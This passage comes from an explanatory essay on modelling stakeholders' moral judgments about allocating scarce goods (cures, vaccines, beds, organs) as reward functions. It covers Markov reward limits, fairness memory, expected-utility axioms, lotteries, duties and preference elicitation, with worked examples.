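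A modeller who picks the wrong definition will misread people's answers. Someone who judges plans by the undiscounted sum of the three state values, with the weights and thresholds above, is indifferent between AAA and BAA. A modeller who has the weights right but assumes that this person adds up gains would infer a threshold for A of about 0.53 instead of 0.4. The modeller would conclude that the person wants more of A's members cured before B's turn, when the person actually values early cures more than the modeller assumed.

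### What a memoryless reward cannot express

Under both definitions, the number the modeller adds at each step depends only on the states at that step. In the epidemic, the states partly record the past, because people who have had the cure stay cured. Many goods leave no such record. If a hospital bed becomes free every Monday and last week's patient has gone home, each week starts in the same state.

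Suppose that in each of two weeks an elderly patient (A) and a caregiver (B) need the only bed, and their cases are otherwise alike. A stakeholder thinks the hospital could defend either choice but must treat like cases alike. AA and BB are then both acceptable, and AB and BA are not. Let r₁(A) be the reward for choosing A in the first week, r₂(A) the reward for choosing A in the second, and so on. Then

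G(AA) + G(BB) = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = G(AB) + G(BA).

If both consistent plans scored higher than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Discounting doesn't help, because r₂ can already include the discount. Giving the two weeks different rewards doesn't help either. With a reward of 3 for A and 2 for B in each week, AA scores 6, the mixed plans score 5 and BB scores 4, so BB comes last even though it is one of the two acceptable plans.

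The same equation rules out a reward for turn-taking, where AB and BA are acceptable and AA and BB are not. Turn-taking is probably the more common moral view of the two, and is familiar from dividing chores between children.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this limit in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered rewards that can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They proved that some sets of acceptable policies, some rankings of policies and some rankings of trajectories cannot be expressed by any such reward. In one example, which has the same structure as turn-taking, an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. In another example, which resembles the demand for consistency,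 an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

Whether a suitable reward exists can depend on how strictly it must match the stakeholder's view. Suppose the stakeholder objects only to BB. If the three acceptable plans must all score the same, A and B must earn equal rewards in each week, so BB ties with the rest. If the acceptable plans only have to beat BB, rewards of 3 for A and 2 for B are enough, since AA scores 6, AB and BA score 5, and BB scores 4. Abel and colleagues treat these as separate standards. The looser one can be met here, but only by ranking AA above AB and BA, although the stakeholder never said it was better. The hospital equation rules out even the looser standard for consistency and turn-taking.

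Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets could not be expressed as a reward, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Moral views are not random sets of policies, so we cannot use these shares to estimate how often the problem would arise with real stakeholders.

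A planner can, however, check whether a suitable reward exists in a particular case. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either finds one or shows that none exists, provided the environment is finite and fully known. It turns the requirements into linear equations and inequalities in the rewards and looks for a solution. In the hospital example the inequalities contradict each other, so the planner would know before asking any further questions that the state has to record more.

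### Checking fairness along the way

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a problem much like AAB and BAA. A programme has 80,000 vaccine doses to divide between countries A and B over four months. It can send 20,000 a month to A for two months and then 20,000 a month to B, which may be cheaper, or send 10,000 to each country every month. Each country gets 40,000 doses either way, but the second plan may seem fairer, especially if early vaccination prevents illness. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, explicitly aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

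Alamdari and colleagues describe such judgments with three separate functions. A status function, U, takes the history so far and returns one number per recipient, such as the number of doses each country has received. An aggregation function turns those numbers into a fairness score. It can be any of the welfare functions, and an extended version combines the results from several dates. A filter function, B, picks the dates on which to check fairness.

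Long-term fairness is assessed only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, anytime fairness after every step, and bounded fairness whenever some condition holds, for instance after every million doses. The table applies these ideas to four plans using maximin, so the score on each date is the smaller of the two countries' totals, in thousands of doses. Scores from multiple checks are added. Each letter stands for a monthly shipment of 20,000 doses.

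| Plan | Smaller total after each month | Check at the end | Check every two months | Check every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 0, 0, 20, 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| ABAB | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| ABBA | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Equal shipments | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Choosing when to check fairness is also a moral choice. If the checks come every two months, alternating shipments look the same as equal ones, and a planner who knows the dates can favour one country between checks. The same scheme covers both returns in the epidemic model if Φ replaces the fairness score. Without discounting, the sum of gains ranks plans from a given start by long-term fairness, and the sum of state values ranks them by a version of anytime fairness.

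ABAB and ABBA get the same scores in every column, yet under ABAB, A is ahead after the first and third months and B never is. Under ABBA, each country is ahead once. Scoring each date separately ignores who was ahead. Alamdari and colleagues therefore suggest adding up how far each recipient is above or below the average over time, and only then combining the recipients. A's accumulated lead, in thousands of doses, is 40 under AABB, 20 under ABAB and zero under ABBA. On this measure, ABBA is as fair as equal shipments. A stakeholder could reasonably object that a month without vaccine causes deaths, which a later lead cannot reverse.

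The status function also needs a unit, which can be a person or a group. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) measure fairness over time for both individuals and groups, and find that fairness at one level does not necessarily bring fairness at the other. If health workers make ten calls to patients in group A and ten to patients in group B, the groups are treated equally, but one patient in A may have received all ten of that group's calls.

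### Restoring the Markov property

An ordinary Markov reward can express these views once the state includes the relevant history. In the hospital example, the state needs only one extra entry, last week's choice. The reward in the second week is 1 if the hospital makes the same choice again and 0 if it doesn't, so AA and BB score 1, and AB and BA score 0. To reward turn-taking instead, the modeller swaps the two rewards.

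Alamdari and colleagues' general method uses a memory with a finite set of possible values, a starting value and an update rule. After each action, the rule computes the new memory from the old memory, the action and the new state. The planner then chooses actions based on both the state and the memory. With vaccines, the memory can hold the number of doses sent to each country. If fairness is checked every two months, the memory also needs a counter that alternates between 0 and 1, so that the planner receives the fairness score as a reward in months with a check and no reward in other months.

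They prove that a finite memory is enough to track each recipient's status exactly when the status has a finite number of possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute the current value by reading the history one step at a time. A running total of doses doesn't meet these conditions if the programme can go on forever, because the total has no upper limit. In practice programmes end, so a memory large enough for the longest one is enough.

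A planner needs very little memory to follow some views about order. A stakeholder might accept a switch of priority from A to B but object to switching back, since people in B would have planned around their turn. The planner only has to remember which group it served last and whether a switch has already happened, however long the programme lasts. A reward machine, a small automaton that gives rewards as events occur, can represent such rules. In a mining example in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent must find equipment, then collect gold or platinum, and then reach a marketplace. It receives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, and nothing if it completes these steps in the wrong order.

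Memory makes a fair policy possible, but it also gives the learning algorithm more to learn. Reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error, and every extra memory value is another situation to learn about. FairQCM, Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, learns more from each trial. Because the memory doesn't affect what happens in the environment, the algorithm can take one real step and compute what the new memory and the reward would have been if the earlier allocations had been different. It then learns from both the real step and the imagined ones.

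They tested FairQCM in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers. Each customer is at the counter with a probability of 0.8, and a doughnut for an absent customer is wasted. The reward is the logarithm of the Nash product of the customers' totals, after adding one to each total. Over 100 steps, FairQCM achieved higher welfare than the competing learning agents. One of these kept the same record of doughnuts but did not use imagined steps, so FairQCM's lead over it came from the training method rather than the record. Some of that lead may reflect more training per step, because FairQCM learned from batches of 2,048 examples and the other agent from batches of 64. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which learns what to retain from the past, did better than some agents with a hand-designed record. This is useful when nobody knows in advance what the memory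 should contain.

In a second simulation, a bank lends to four people in two groups. At the start, members of group A repay with probability 0.5 and members of group B with probability 0.9. The fairness score falls as the difference in the number of loans to each group grows. FairQCM again did best, and all the methods reached the required profit margin of 10%. The fairness score treats every loan as a benefit, but a borrower who defaults loses 0.1 from their credit score. Equal numbers of loans could therefore leave group A worse off and still be scored as fair. The researchers chose this measure themselves, and they say that applying the framework in practice will require work with experts in each field.

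### The cost of remembering

Exact records quickly become large. With five customers and up to 100 doughnuts, about 97 million sets of totals are possible. Recording only how far each customer is ahead of the least-served one reduces the memory needed, but the planner then cannot calculate the Nash product, which depends on the totals. The lending simulation avoids this problem because its fairness score depends only on the gap between two groups.

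Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, show that for a memory of totals, the number of values per person grows in proportion to the length of the programme, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people. They propose letting the past fade. If uₜ is what a person receives in round t, the memory is

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

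where γₚ is a discount factor for the past, between 0 and 1. When γₚ is 1 the memory is an exact total, and when it is 0 only the current round counts. For any γₚ below 1, Z can never exceed the largest possible uₜ divided by 1 − γₚ. If a person can receive at most 1 per round and γₚ is 0.9, the limit is 10, however long the programme runs. An exact total could reach 1,000 after 1,000 rounds.

The test used ten simulated people and two items per round. Two of the ten always benefited a lot from an item, so a planner based only on efficiency would keep choosing them. An agent with exact totals learned to share fairly over programmes of up to about 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it did no better than an agent with no memory. Agents with a fading memory learned to share fairly at every length tested. The agents used neural networks rather than tables of every possible state, so the failure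 is probably due as much to the growing totals fed into the network as to the number of states. Rescaling the totals might fix part of the problem.

Using a fading memory is also a moral choice. Kumar and Yeoh defend it with the case of Alice, who is alone in the programme for ten rounds before Bob joins. With exact totals, the planner may give Bob nearly everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. Fading memory shortens that period, but it also shortens the time in which a planner makes amends for real neglect. At a γₚ of 0.9, a shortfall loses half its weight in about 6.6 rounds. If rounds are monthly, a shortfall from a year ago has only 28% of its original weight. People who hold restorative principles would presumably reject that.

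For a lasting good such as a cure, a reward based on a fading memory can also favour the wrong order. Kumar and Yeoh base their fairness reward on the change in welfare from one round to the next, as Chen and colleagues do. If future rewards are not discounted, the changes again cancel, so the total reward is the welfare of the final memory. If each phase of doses counts as 1 and γₚ is 0.9, A's memory after AAB is 1.71 and B's is 1. After BAA, A's is 1.9 and B's is 0.81, because B's doses came two phases earlier. Maximin therefore favours AAB, which makes B wait longest, although getting the cure first would have protected B's members at least as much.

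Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research suggesting that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more easily. That supports some fading, but not a particular rate. In their simulations, the rate that worked best depended on the welfare function. The Nash product needed a γₚ of only 0.9, while maximin needed 0.99, a half-life of 69 rounds. These rates reflect how well an algorithm learns, so a planner would have to ask the stakeholders how long a missed turn should count.

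## When a higher reward can be read as more ethically acceptable

With weights of 15 and 10 and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, AAB scores 8 and AAA scores 6. Chen and colleagues would take this to mean that the stakeholder finds AAB more ethically acceptable. They state the link between reward and acceptability as an assumption of their model, and it rests on five premises:

- The stakeholder can compare any two plans.
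- The comparisons are consistent, so they never go round in a circle.
- When a plan's result is uncertain, the stakeholder ranks it by its expected reward.
- The features in the model capture everything that matters to the judgment.
- When the stakeholder picks a plan, the choice expresses a moral judgment, not a personal wish or interest.

An algorithm can fit a reward function to almost any set of answers, whether or not these premises hold, so a planner has to check the premises separately.

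### From a ranking to a scale

If the stakeholder can compare any two plans and does so consistently, the modeller can rank the eight three-phase plans from worst to best and give each a score. Any scores that preserve the order will do. For someone who ranks AAB above BBA and BBA above AAA, the scores 8, 7 and 6 describe the ranking, and so do 8, 7.8 and 6.

The choice between these sets of numbers matters once there is risk. Suppose the planner can choose between the result of BBA for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of AAB's result and a 40% chance of AAA's. The gamble has an expected score of 7.2, so it is the better choice if BBA scores 7 and the worse one if BBA scores 7.8. The stakeholder's ranking of the certain plans is therefore not enough to determine which option the planner should choose.

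John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the other conditions the modeller needs in the 1940s, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies their theorem to sequences of events. The premises about comparing any two plans and being consistent are formally called completeness and transitivity. The theorem adds continuity, which lexicographic views give up, and independence. Suppose a stakeholder prefers AAB to BBA, and a storm might destroy the whole supply whichever plan the planner picks. Independence requires the stakeholder to still prefer AAB, because the storm affects both plans equally.

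Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. The modeller can then use gambles to measure the gaps between scores. Suppose AAB scores 8 and AAA scores 6. If the stakeholder finds BBA exactly as good as an even gamble between them, BBA scores 7. If it takes a 90% chance of AAB to match BBA, BBA scores 7.8. These scores don't make AAB a third better than AAA, because adding 100 to every score would change that ratio without changing any choice.

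The theorem assigns a single utility to each whole trajectory. Bowling and colleagues split this utility into rewards by setting each step's reward to the increase in utility at that step, but such a reward may depend on all the earlier steps. They show that a memoryless reward requires a fifth axiom, which a stakeholder who wants the groups to take turns would violate. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops axioms for preferences that depend on the past.

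Instead of asking about gambles, Chen and colleagues get their scale by assuming that people choose more reliably when the gap in reward is larger. A gap of 2 corresponds to choosing the higher-reward plan 88% of the time. But someone can be quite certain that AAB is better than BBA while thinking it only slightly better. A planner who uses the fitted scores to weigh risks is assuming that people choose more reliably when the moral difference is larger, which the survey cannot test.

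### Plans that a person cannot rank

Completeness requires a stakeholder either to prefer one of two plans or to be indifferent between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people often face pairs of options in which neither is better and the two are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) defends this argument and gives the allocation of medical resources in a pandemic as a core example.

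Chang's argument relies on small improvements. Suppose a stakeholder compares a plan that starts with caregivers and a plan that starts with the medically vulnerable, and thinks neither is better. If the plans were equally good, adding ten doses to the caregivers' plan would make it better. But even with the extra doses, the stakeholder may be unable to rank them. A single reward function cannot represent this, because when two plans have the same score, any improvement to one puts it ahead.

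The stakeholder may just be unsure which plan is better. Chang answers with the example of someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet only by which tastes better to them. They have tried both and know everything relevant, yet adding whipped cream to the pie may still not settle the choice. This answer is less convincing for epidemics. People are authorities on their own taste, but they can be mistaken or undecided about what caregivers and vulnerable patients are owed, so uncertainty remains a plausible explanation for the stakeholder's indecision.

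The survey could not separate the two. Chen and colleagues asked respondents to indicate the more acceptable plan in each pair, and someone who finds the plans on a par presumably picks one anyway. The model treats such answers as a sign of nearly equal rewards. If a small improvement adds 0.1 to a plan's reward, the predicted chance of choosing that plan rises from 50% to 52.5%, which is far too little to detect in 20 answers. Chang also holds that people can settle a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Some respondents may therefore have formed their view while answering.

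A modeller can represent parity by keeping several reward functions for one person and ranking one plan above another only when it scores higher under all of them. Suppose the stakeholder accepts two sets of weights as reasonable, 15 and 10 or 10 and 15, with the thresholds unchanged. AAB scores 8 and 7 under the two sets, BBA scores 7 and 8, and AAA scores 6 and 4. AAB therefore ranks above AAA, but neither AAB nor BBA ranks above the other, even after a small improvement to one of them. The planner gets no recommendation between AAB and BBA. Goodman would accept this, since he thinks people have to make such choices themselves.

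A stakeholder's preferences can also be inconsistent for understandable reasons. Suppose a stakeholder ranks one group above another when at least two of the three families of principles favour it. In this stakeholder's view, prioritarian principles rank the elderly first, then caregivers, then people who complied with health advice. Distributive principles rank caregivers first, then compliant people, then the elderly. Restorative principles rank compliant people first, then the elderly for their past contributions, then caregivers. By two to one, the stakeholder therefore ranks the elderly above caregivers, caregivers above compliant people, and compliant people above the elderly.

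No reward function fits that circle of preferences. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can be cyclical. A stakeholder who noticed the circle would probably revise one of the answers, but a planner who asks about only some pairs may never find it, and a fitting method that allows for error will treat one of the three answers as a mistake. Separately, people also give different answers to the same question at different times.

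### Wanting a fair chance

Two patients with equal claims to an organ will die without a transplant, and the hospital has only one. *From Choice to Chance?* asks whether the person deciding must hold a lottery in such a case, and reports that many writers in ethics, welfare economics and political science think they must.

A reward function that depends only on who gets the organ can never favour the lottery. If saving either patient is worth 1, a fair lottery is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as choosing one of them. If one patient counts for more, the lottery scores lower than choosing that patient, because the average of two unequal values is less than the larger one.

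The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967 against a theorem John Harsanyi used to support utilitarianism. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates his point that a utilitarian who weights two people equally is indifferent between the options, while basic fairness favours the lottery. According to *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), the example shows how the independence axiom excludes any concern for equal chances in themselves. If saving one patient is as good as saving the other, the axiom implies that changing who gets the organ on one side of the coin makes the toss no better or worse, so the toss is exactly as good as giving the organ to the same patient either way.

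Harsanyi defended the independence axiom in 1975 by arguing that people who act for society must meet "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen replied that he did not think higher standards required the axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which recounts the exchange, adds that someone acting for society might reasonably be more cautious than the individuals concerned, which Harsanyi's assumptions also rule out. A planner who wants to record what stakeholders think doesn't need to decide who was right, because a reward function that cannot represent a stakeholder's preference for the toss misdescribes that stakeholder even if Harsanyi was right about rationality.

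The modeller can reply that the chance is part of the outcome. "The first patient gets the organ after a fair toss" and "the first patient gets the organ because the doctor chose them" are different outcomes, worth perhaps 1.2 and 1. The toss then has an expected reward of 1.2, which is higher than the reward for choosing a patient directly. The state must also record whether a toss has taken place. This record explains why the doctor shouldn't toss again after the coin has picked a patient, because both patients have already had their chance.

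The repair creates two problems. If the modeller may add any detail to an outcome, no choice could count against the independence axiom, because some detail will always explain the choice away. The modeller therefore has to argue that the added detail matters morally. The theorem also requires the stakeholder to compare every possible gamble over outcomes, including nonsensical ones, such as a gamble in which the first patient is certain to win a fair toss. The reconciliation in *Social preferences and expected utility* (2023) is more restrictive, because someone who cares about equal chances can satisfy expected utility only if their dislike of randomisation in their own affairs offsets their liking for it between people.

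An allocation can be fair in expectation but unfair in outcome, or the reverse. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) studies when goods of uncertain value can be divided so that nobody envies anyone else's share. In one example, an allocation that is envy-free in expectation has less than a 1% chance of being envy-free once the values are known, while another that is not envy-free in expectation has a 99% chance.

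Repeating an allocation brings actual shares closer to expected shares. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies fairness in expectation by treating a single allocation as one of many repeated decisions. If a hospital tosses a coin for each of 100 beds to decide which of two groups gets it, each group will usually get between 40 and 60. The tosses roughly even out for the groups, but not for a patient who dies after losing the only toss they were in.

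In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) exclude random policies, such as lotteries, from their method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Chen and colleagues' survey didn't offer lotteries, so the fitted rewards provide no evidence about whether respondents would have wanted one.

### Duties that nothing outweighs

Some stakeholders hold that a planner must never do certain things, such as take a ventilator away from a patient who still needs it. A modeller who gives this act a penalty of 100 implicitly accepts that a gain of 101 would justify it. Kolker and colleagues object to such trade-offs. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they say does not match intuition.

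Unlike a finite penalty, the lexicographic lists described earlier avoid exchange rates between aims. Shakerinava and colleagues consider these lists appropriate only where people refuse to trade one aim against another, and suggest that such cases may be less common in practice.

A planner might instead set a limit, such as at most 100 expected deaths, and seek the most cures within it. In general, neither a reward function nor a lexicographic list can express that rule. Suppose plan X leads to 110 deaths and 700 cures, and plan Y to 100 deaths and 600 cures. The planner must choose Y, because X exceeds the limit. Now give each plan an even chance of being replaced by plan Z, which has 80 deaths and 500 cures. X then has 95 expected deaths and 600 expected cures, and Y has 90 and 550. Both are within the limit, so the planner switches to X, although the chance of Z is the same in both cases.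 This violates independence, which the lexicographic theorem also requires. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

Duties about the planner's own conduct raise a different difficulty. Suppose the planner has promised deliveries to three clinics, one in March and two in April, and must break either the March promise or both April promises. With a penalty of 10 per broken promise, breaking the March promise incurs a penalty of 10 and keeping it incurs 20. A lexicographic list with broken promises as its first entry also favours breaking the March promise. But a stakeholder may think that the planner must keep today's promise even if that means breaking more later.

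A modeller can reproduce this verdict by setting the penalty for a broken promise at 25 in March and 10 in April. Philosophers call the general strategy consequentializing, which means counting any act that a moral theory forbids as a bad part of the outcome, then ranking outcomes so that the act the theory requires always has the best one. Defenders think this can turn almost any plausible theory into a ranking. Critics reply that the ranking may have to differ between people and between moments, and that it reproduces a theory's verdicts but not the reasons for them.

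In the clinics example, the stakeholder doesn't believe that breaking a promise in March is two and a half times as bad as breaking one in April. If asked whether a programme with a single broken promise in March is worse than one with a single broken promise in April, the stakeholder would see no difference. The criticism therefore matters for inference, because the penalties that lead to the right advice in March would predict the wrong answer to that question. It may be simpler to leave the penalties equal and remove the forbidden action from the planner's options, as long as at least one permitted action always remains.

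### Norms and reasons

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) respond to a proposal to teach machines human values by inferring rewards from people's behaviour. They think rewards are the wrong way to represent much of ethics, because people judge an action partly by the intention behind it, the reasons for it, the norms it follows and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Two planners might both carry out AAB, one because A's members are in greater need and the other because they are the planner's friends. The allocations earn the same reward, but most people would judge the planners differently.

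A modeller can answer that people surveyed about allocation plans are judging the plans, not the planner's character. A reward function with named features also gives some reasons for a plan, such as too few caregivers being immune. These reasons are limited, because the same threshold for "too few" can fit several moral views and so gives little guidance when circumstances change.

Arnold and colleagues also object that memoryless rewards cannot capture norms that extend over time, such as turn-taking. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested another such norm in simulation. A care robot should help a person only if the person's latest signal gave consent, but the state records a signal only at the moment the person gives it. The researchers inferred a reward function from demonstrations of the correct behaviour. In each of 500 trials, the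 robot following the inferred reward did the wrong thing between 30% and 70% of the time.

The obvious remedy is to add the latest signal to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues object that designers would have to know which parts of the past matter to a norm before the norm has been learned, and that this is virtually the same as knowing the norm. Their objection is strong for a machine that must learn norms by watching people in open-ended situations, but weaker for a planner with a single allocation problem, who can ask stakeholders what they care about before designing the state. Their method learns norms as formulas in temporal logic and builds the necessary memory automatically, but designers still have to supply the basic facts that the formulas refer to, such as whether someone has given consent.

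Explicit norms don't remove trade-offs either. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) handle conflicts by giving each norm a finite weight and measuring a violation by the number of time steps the agent would have to ignore to comply. They then look for the policy with the lowest expected total of weighted violations. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and discounting is ignored, violating the more important norm for one step is as bad as violating the other for four. The result is close to a reward function with a memory, and like other reward functions it has difficulty with duties that nothing may outweigh.

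Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the planner first finds the actions that satisfy the norms as far as possible, then maximises reward among them. This suits allocation when stakeholders can state some duties directly, such as never overriding a refusal of treatment, but can express their priorities between groups only by comparing cases. The reward function then has to represent only those priorities.

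### Four readings of the number

Even if the model fits well, a planner can read AAB's higher score in at least four ways:

| Reading | What it claims | What it needs besides a good fit |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by this person | The person would choose AAB over AAA | Nothing more |
| Acceptable to this person | The person could accept AAB on moral grounds | Evidence that the answers are moral judgments, and a question about where acceptability begins |
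| Permissible | A planner who chooses AAB does nothing wrong | A moral argument that goes beyond this person's opinion |
| Right | The planner ought to choose AAB | An argument that rules out the other available plans |

The planner has to know what respondents were considering when they chose before it can infer moral acceptability from their preferences. A parent might put caregivers first because children need them, or because the parent would be among the first to get the cure. Chen and colleagues asked which policy respondents believed was "more acceptable from a moral standpoint" and had them briefly justify each choice in writing. This should discourage openly selfish answers, although people can find moral reasons for choices that benefit them. A planner could also check whether respondents tend to favour the groups they belong to.

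Chen and colleagues treat "more preferable" and "more ethically acceptable" as the same thing in their model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) opposes the more general practice of basing what ought to happen on preferences, and disputes that maximising expected utility is the standard of rational choice. A planner can accept both criticisms and still use people's preferences as evidence of their moral beliefs, provided people were asked about those beliefs.

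A ranking also doesn't establish which plans are acceptable. Imagine two stakeholders who both rank AAB first, BBA second, and AAA and BBB joint last. One would accept any of the four plans, while the other would accept none, believing the government should have bought more doses. They answer every comparison the same way, so the modeller fits the same reward function to both.

The planner has to ask the stakeholder directly which plans they could accept, because zero on the reward scale is not a moral boundary. In the epidemic model, zero is the value of a state in which nobody has had the cure, and Bowling and colleagues assign it to a history in which nothing has happened. If the stakeholder could accept AAB and BBA but not AAA, the boundary falls somewhere between 6 and 7. It may move when the options change, since someone who rejects AAA while AAB is available might accept it if the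 only alternative is to let the doses expire.

Whether a planning method ranks policies by ethical acceptability or sets a minimum standard affects what it can recommend. Kolker and colleagues describe an earlier framework that treats a moral principle as a constraint, so that sometimes no policy is acceptable. Their own method always returns the policy least open to moral objection in hindsight. A hospital in an emergency needs such a recommendation, but the least objectionable plan may still be unacceptable.

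Chen and colleagues claim only a comparative form of the second reading, that the stakeholder finds the higher-scoring plan more ethically acceptable than the other. They do not claim that the stakeholder would accept either plan, or that either is permissible or right. The claim also does not cover comparisons between people, because each person's scale has its own unit and zero. An 8 for one stakeholder need not mean a stronger conviction than a 6 for another.

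## Inferring a reward from comparisons between allocation plans

To estimate a stakeholder's weights and thresholds, a planner can show them two plans, ask which is morally more acceptable, revise its estimates, and use the revised estimates to pick the next pair. Chen and colleagues repeated this 20 times with each respondent. The method comes from robotics, where Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used it to learn how people want a self-driving car to behave, first in simulation and then with real users. They chose comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate the behaviour they want or to say how much reward it deserves. Both problems arise in an epidemic, because nobody can demonstrate a vaccination programme and few people could say whether caregivers deserve a weight of 15 or 12.

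### From an answer to a probability

The two plans in a question start from the same state and have the same number of phases. If the starting states differed, a respondent might judge those states instead of the allocations. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) also uses the same starting state for both options to keep them comparable, but that state can differ between questions.

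The respondent sees the projected effects of both plans and picks one. Chen (2022) observes that people can easily say which groups should come first but find it harder to give the exact share at which a group has had enough. The planner therefore has to infer the thresholds from the choices rather than ask for them directly. Chen's dissertation, *Fairness Methods in Optimization and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a longer account of the survey.

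To learn from an answer, the planner needs to know how likely it would be under each possible reward function. Chen and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing plan τ₁ over plan τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | w, c) = exp G(τ₁) / [exp G(τ₁) + exp G(τ₂)],

where G is the return of a plan for someone with weights w and thresholds c. Only the difference between the two returns matters. With no difference the respondent is equally likely to pick either plan, and a lead of 1, 2 or 3 points raises the probability of picking the better one to 73%, 88% or 95%. People sometimes choose the plan that scores lower by their own values, so a single answer never rules a reward function out completely.

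### One update by hand

Suppose the planner knows that a stakeholder's weights are 15 for A and 10 for B, that B's threshold is 0.8, and that later rewards are not discounted. The planner is unsure only of A's threshold. Under hypothesis 1 it is 0.4, and under hypothesis 2 it is 1, so A does not have enough until everyone in it has the cure. The planner considers both hypotheses equally likely and asks the stakeholder to choose between AAB and AAA.

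Under hypothesis 1, AAB scores 8 and AAA scores 6, so the stakeholder picks AAB with probability 0.881. Under hypothesis 2, AAA scores 9 because the third phase for A still counts, and the probability of picking AAB falls to 0.269.

The stakeholder picks AAB. Bayes' rule tells the planner to multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescale the results so they add up to 1:

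Hypothesis 1: 0.5 × 0.881 = 0.4405

Hypothesis 2: 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.1345

The total is 0.575, so the planner now gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.4405 / 0.575 = 76.6%. If the stakeholder had picked AAA, that probability would have dropped to 14%.

This result depends on which hypotheses the planner considers. A stakeholder with weights of 5 and 10 and no threshold for A would also tend to pick AAB, because it would score 4 and AAA only 3. If the planner had started with even odds between this third hypothesis and the first, the same answer would have raised the probability of the first to only 54.6%. The choice of AAB is therefore good evidence against a high weight on A without a threshold, but it barely helps the planner tell a threshold from a low weight on A.

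The planner can use each posterior as the prior for the next question, provided the answers are independent once w and c are fixed. Asking about AAB and AAA again and getting the same answer would then raise the probability of hypothesis 1 from 76.6% to 91.5%. But a stakeholder who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, so the planner would learn almost nothing new about the threshold and more about how consistent the stakeholder is.

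### Twelve unknown numbers

In the actual survey, the planner must estimate six weights and six thresholds, which have infinitely many possible combinations. Chen and colleagues represent their current beliefs about these values with a sample of combinations, drawn so that more plausible ones appear more often. After each answer, they update the beliefs and draw a new sample. A larger sample is more accurate but makes the respondent wait longer for the next question.

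For their point estimates, Chen and colleagues average the weights and thresholds in the sample. The average is convenient but can misrepresent beliefs that are split between distinct possibilities. After the stakeholder picks AAB over AAA in the small example, the average threshold for A is 0.766 × 0.4 + 0.234 × 1, or about 0.54. With that threshold, the rejected plan AAA scores 8.1, slightly more than AAB's 8. Averaging the two hypotheses' predictions instead gives a 74% probability that the stakeholder would pick AAB again. A planner should therefore use the whole sample for predictions and the averages only as a summary.

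The answers also provide limited information. In *APReL*, which describes a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out that one comparison provides at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Twenty answers therefore provide at most 20 bits, while placing each of 12 numbers in the correct tenth of its range takes about 40 bits if every combination is equally likely at the start. With 20 answers, a planner can learn the broad order of someone's priorities and perhaps a few of the thresholds, but not all 12 numbers with any precision.

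### Choosing the next question

Each starting state has 216 three-phase plans, which make 23,220 possible pairs. Queries should use the pairs whose comparisons give the most information about the reward, and researchers have measured this information in different ways.

Sadigh and colleagues pick the question that removes the most volume from the space of possible reward functions. In the worked update, this volume is the total probability of the two hypotheses, which started at 1. The answer AAB left 0.575 before rescaling, so it removed 0.425. The answer AAA would have removed 0.575. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the expected removal is 0.489. Sadigh and colleagues prove a bound on the number of questions the method needs, and in their driving simulations it learned faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions.

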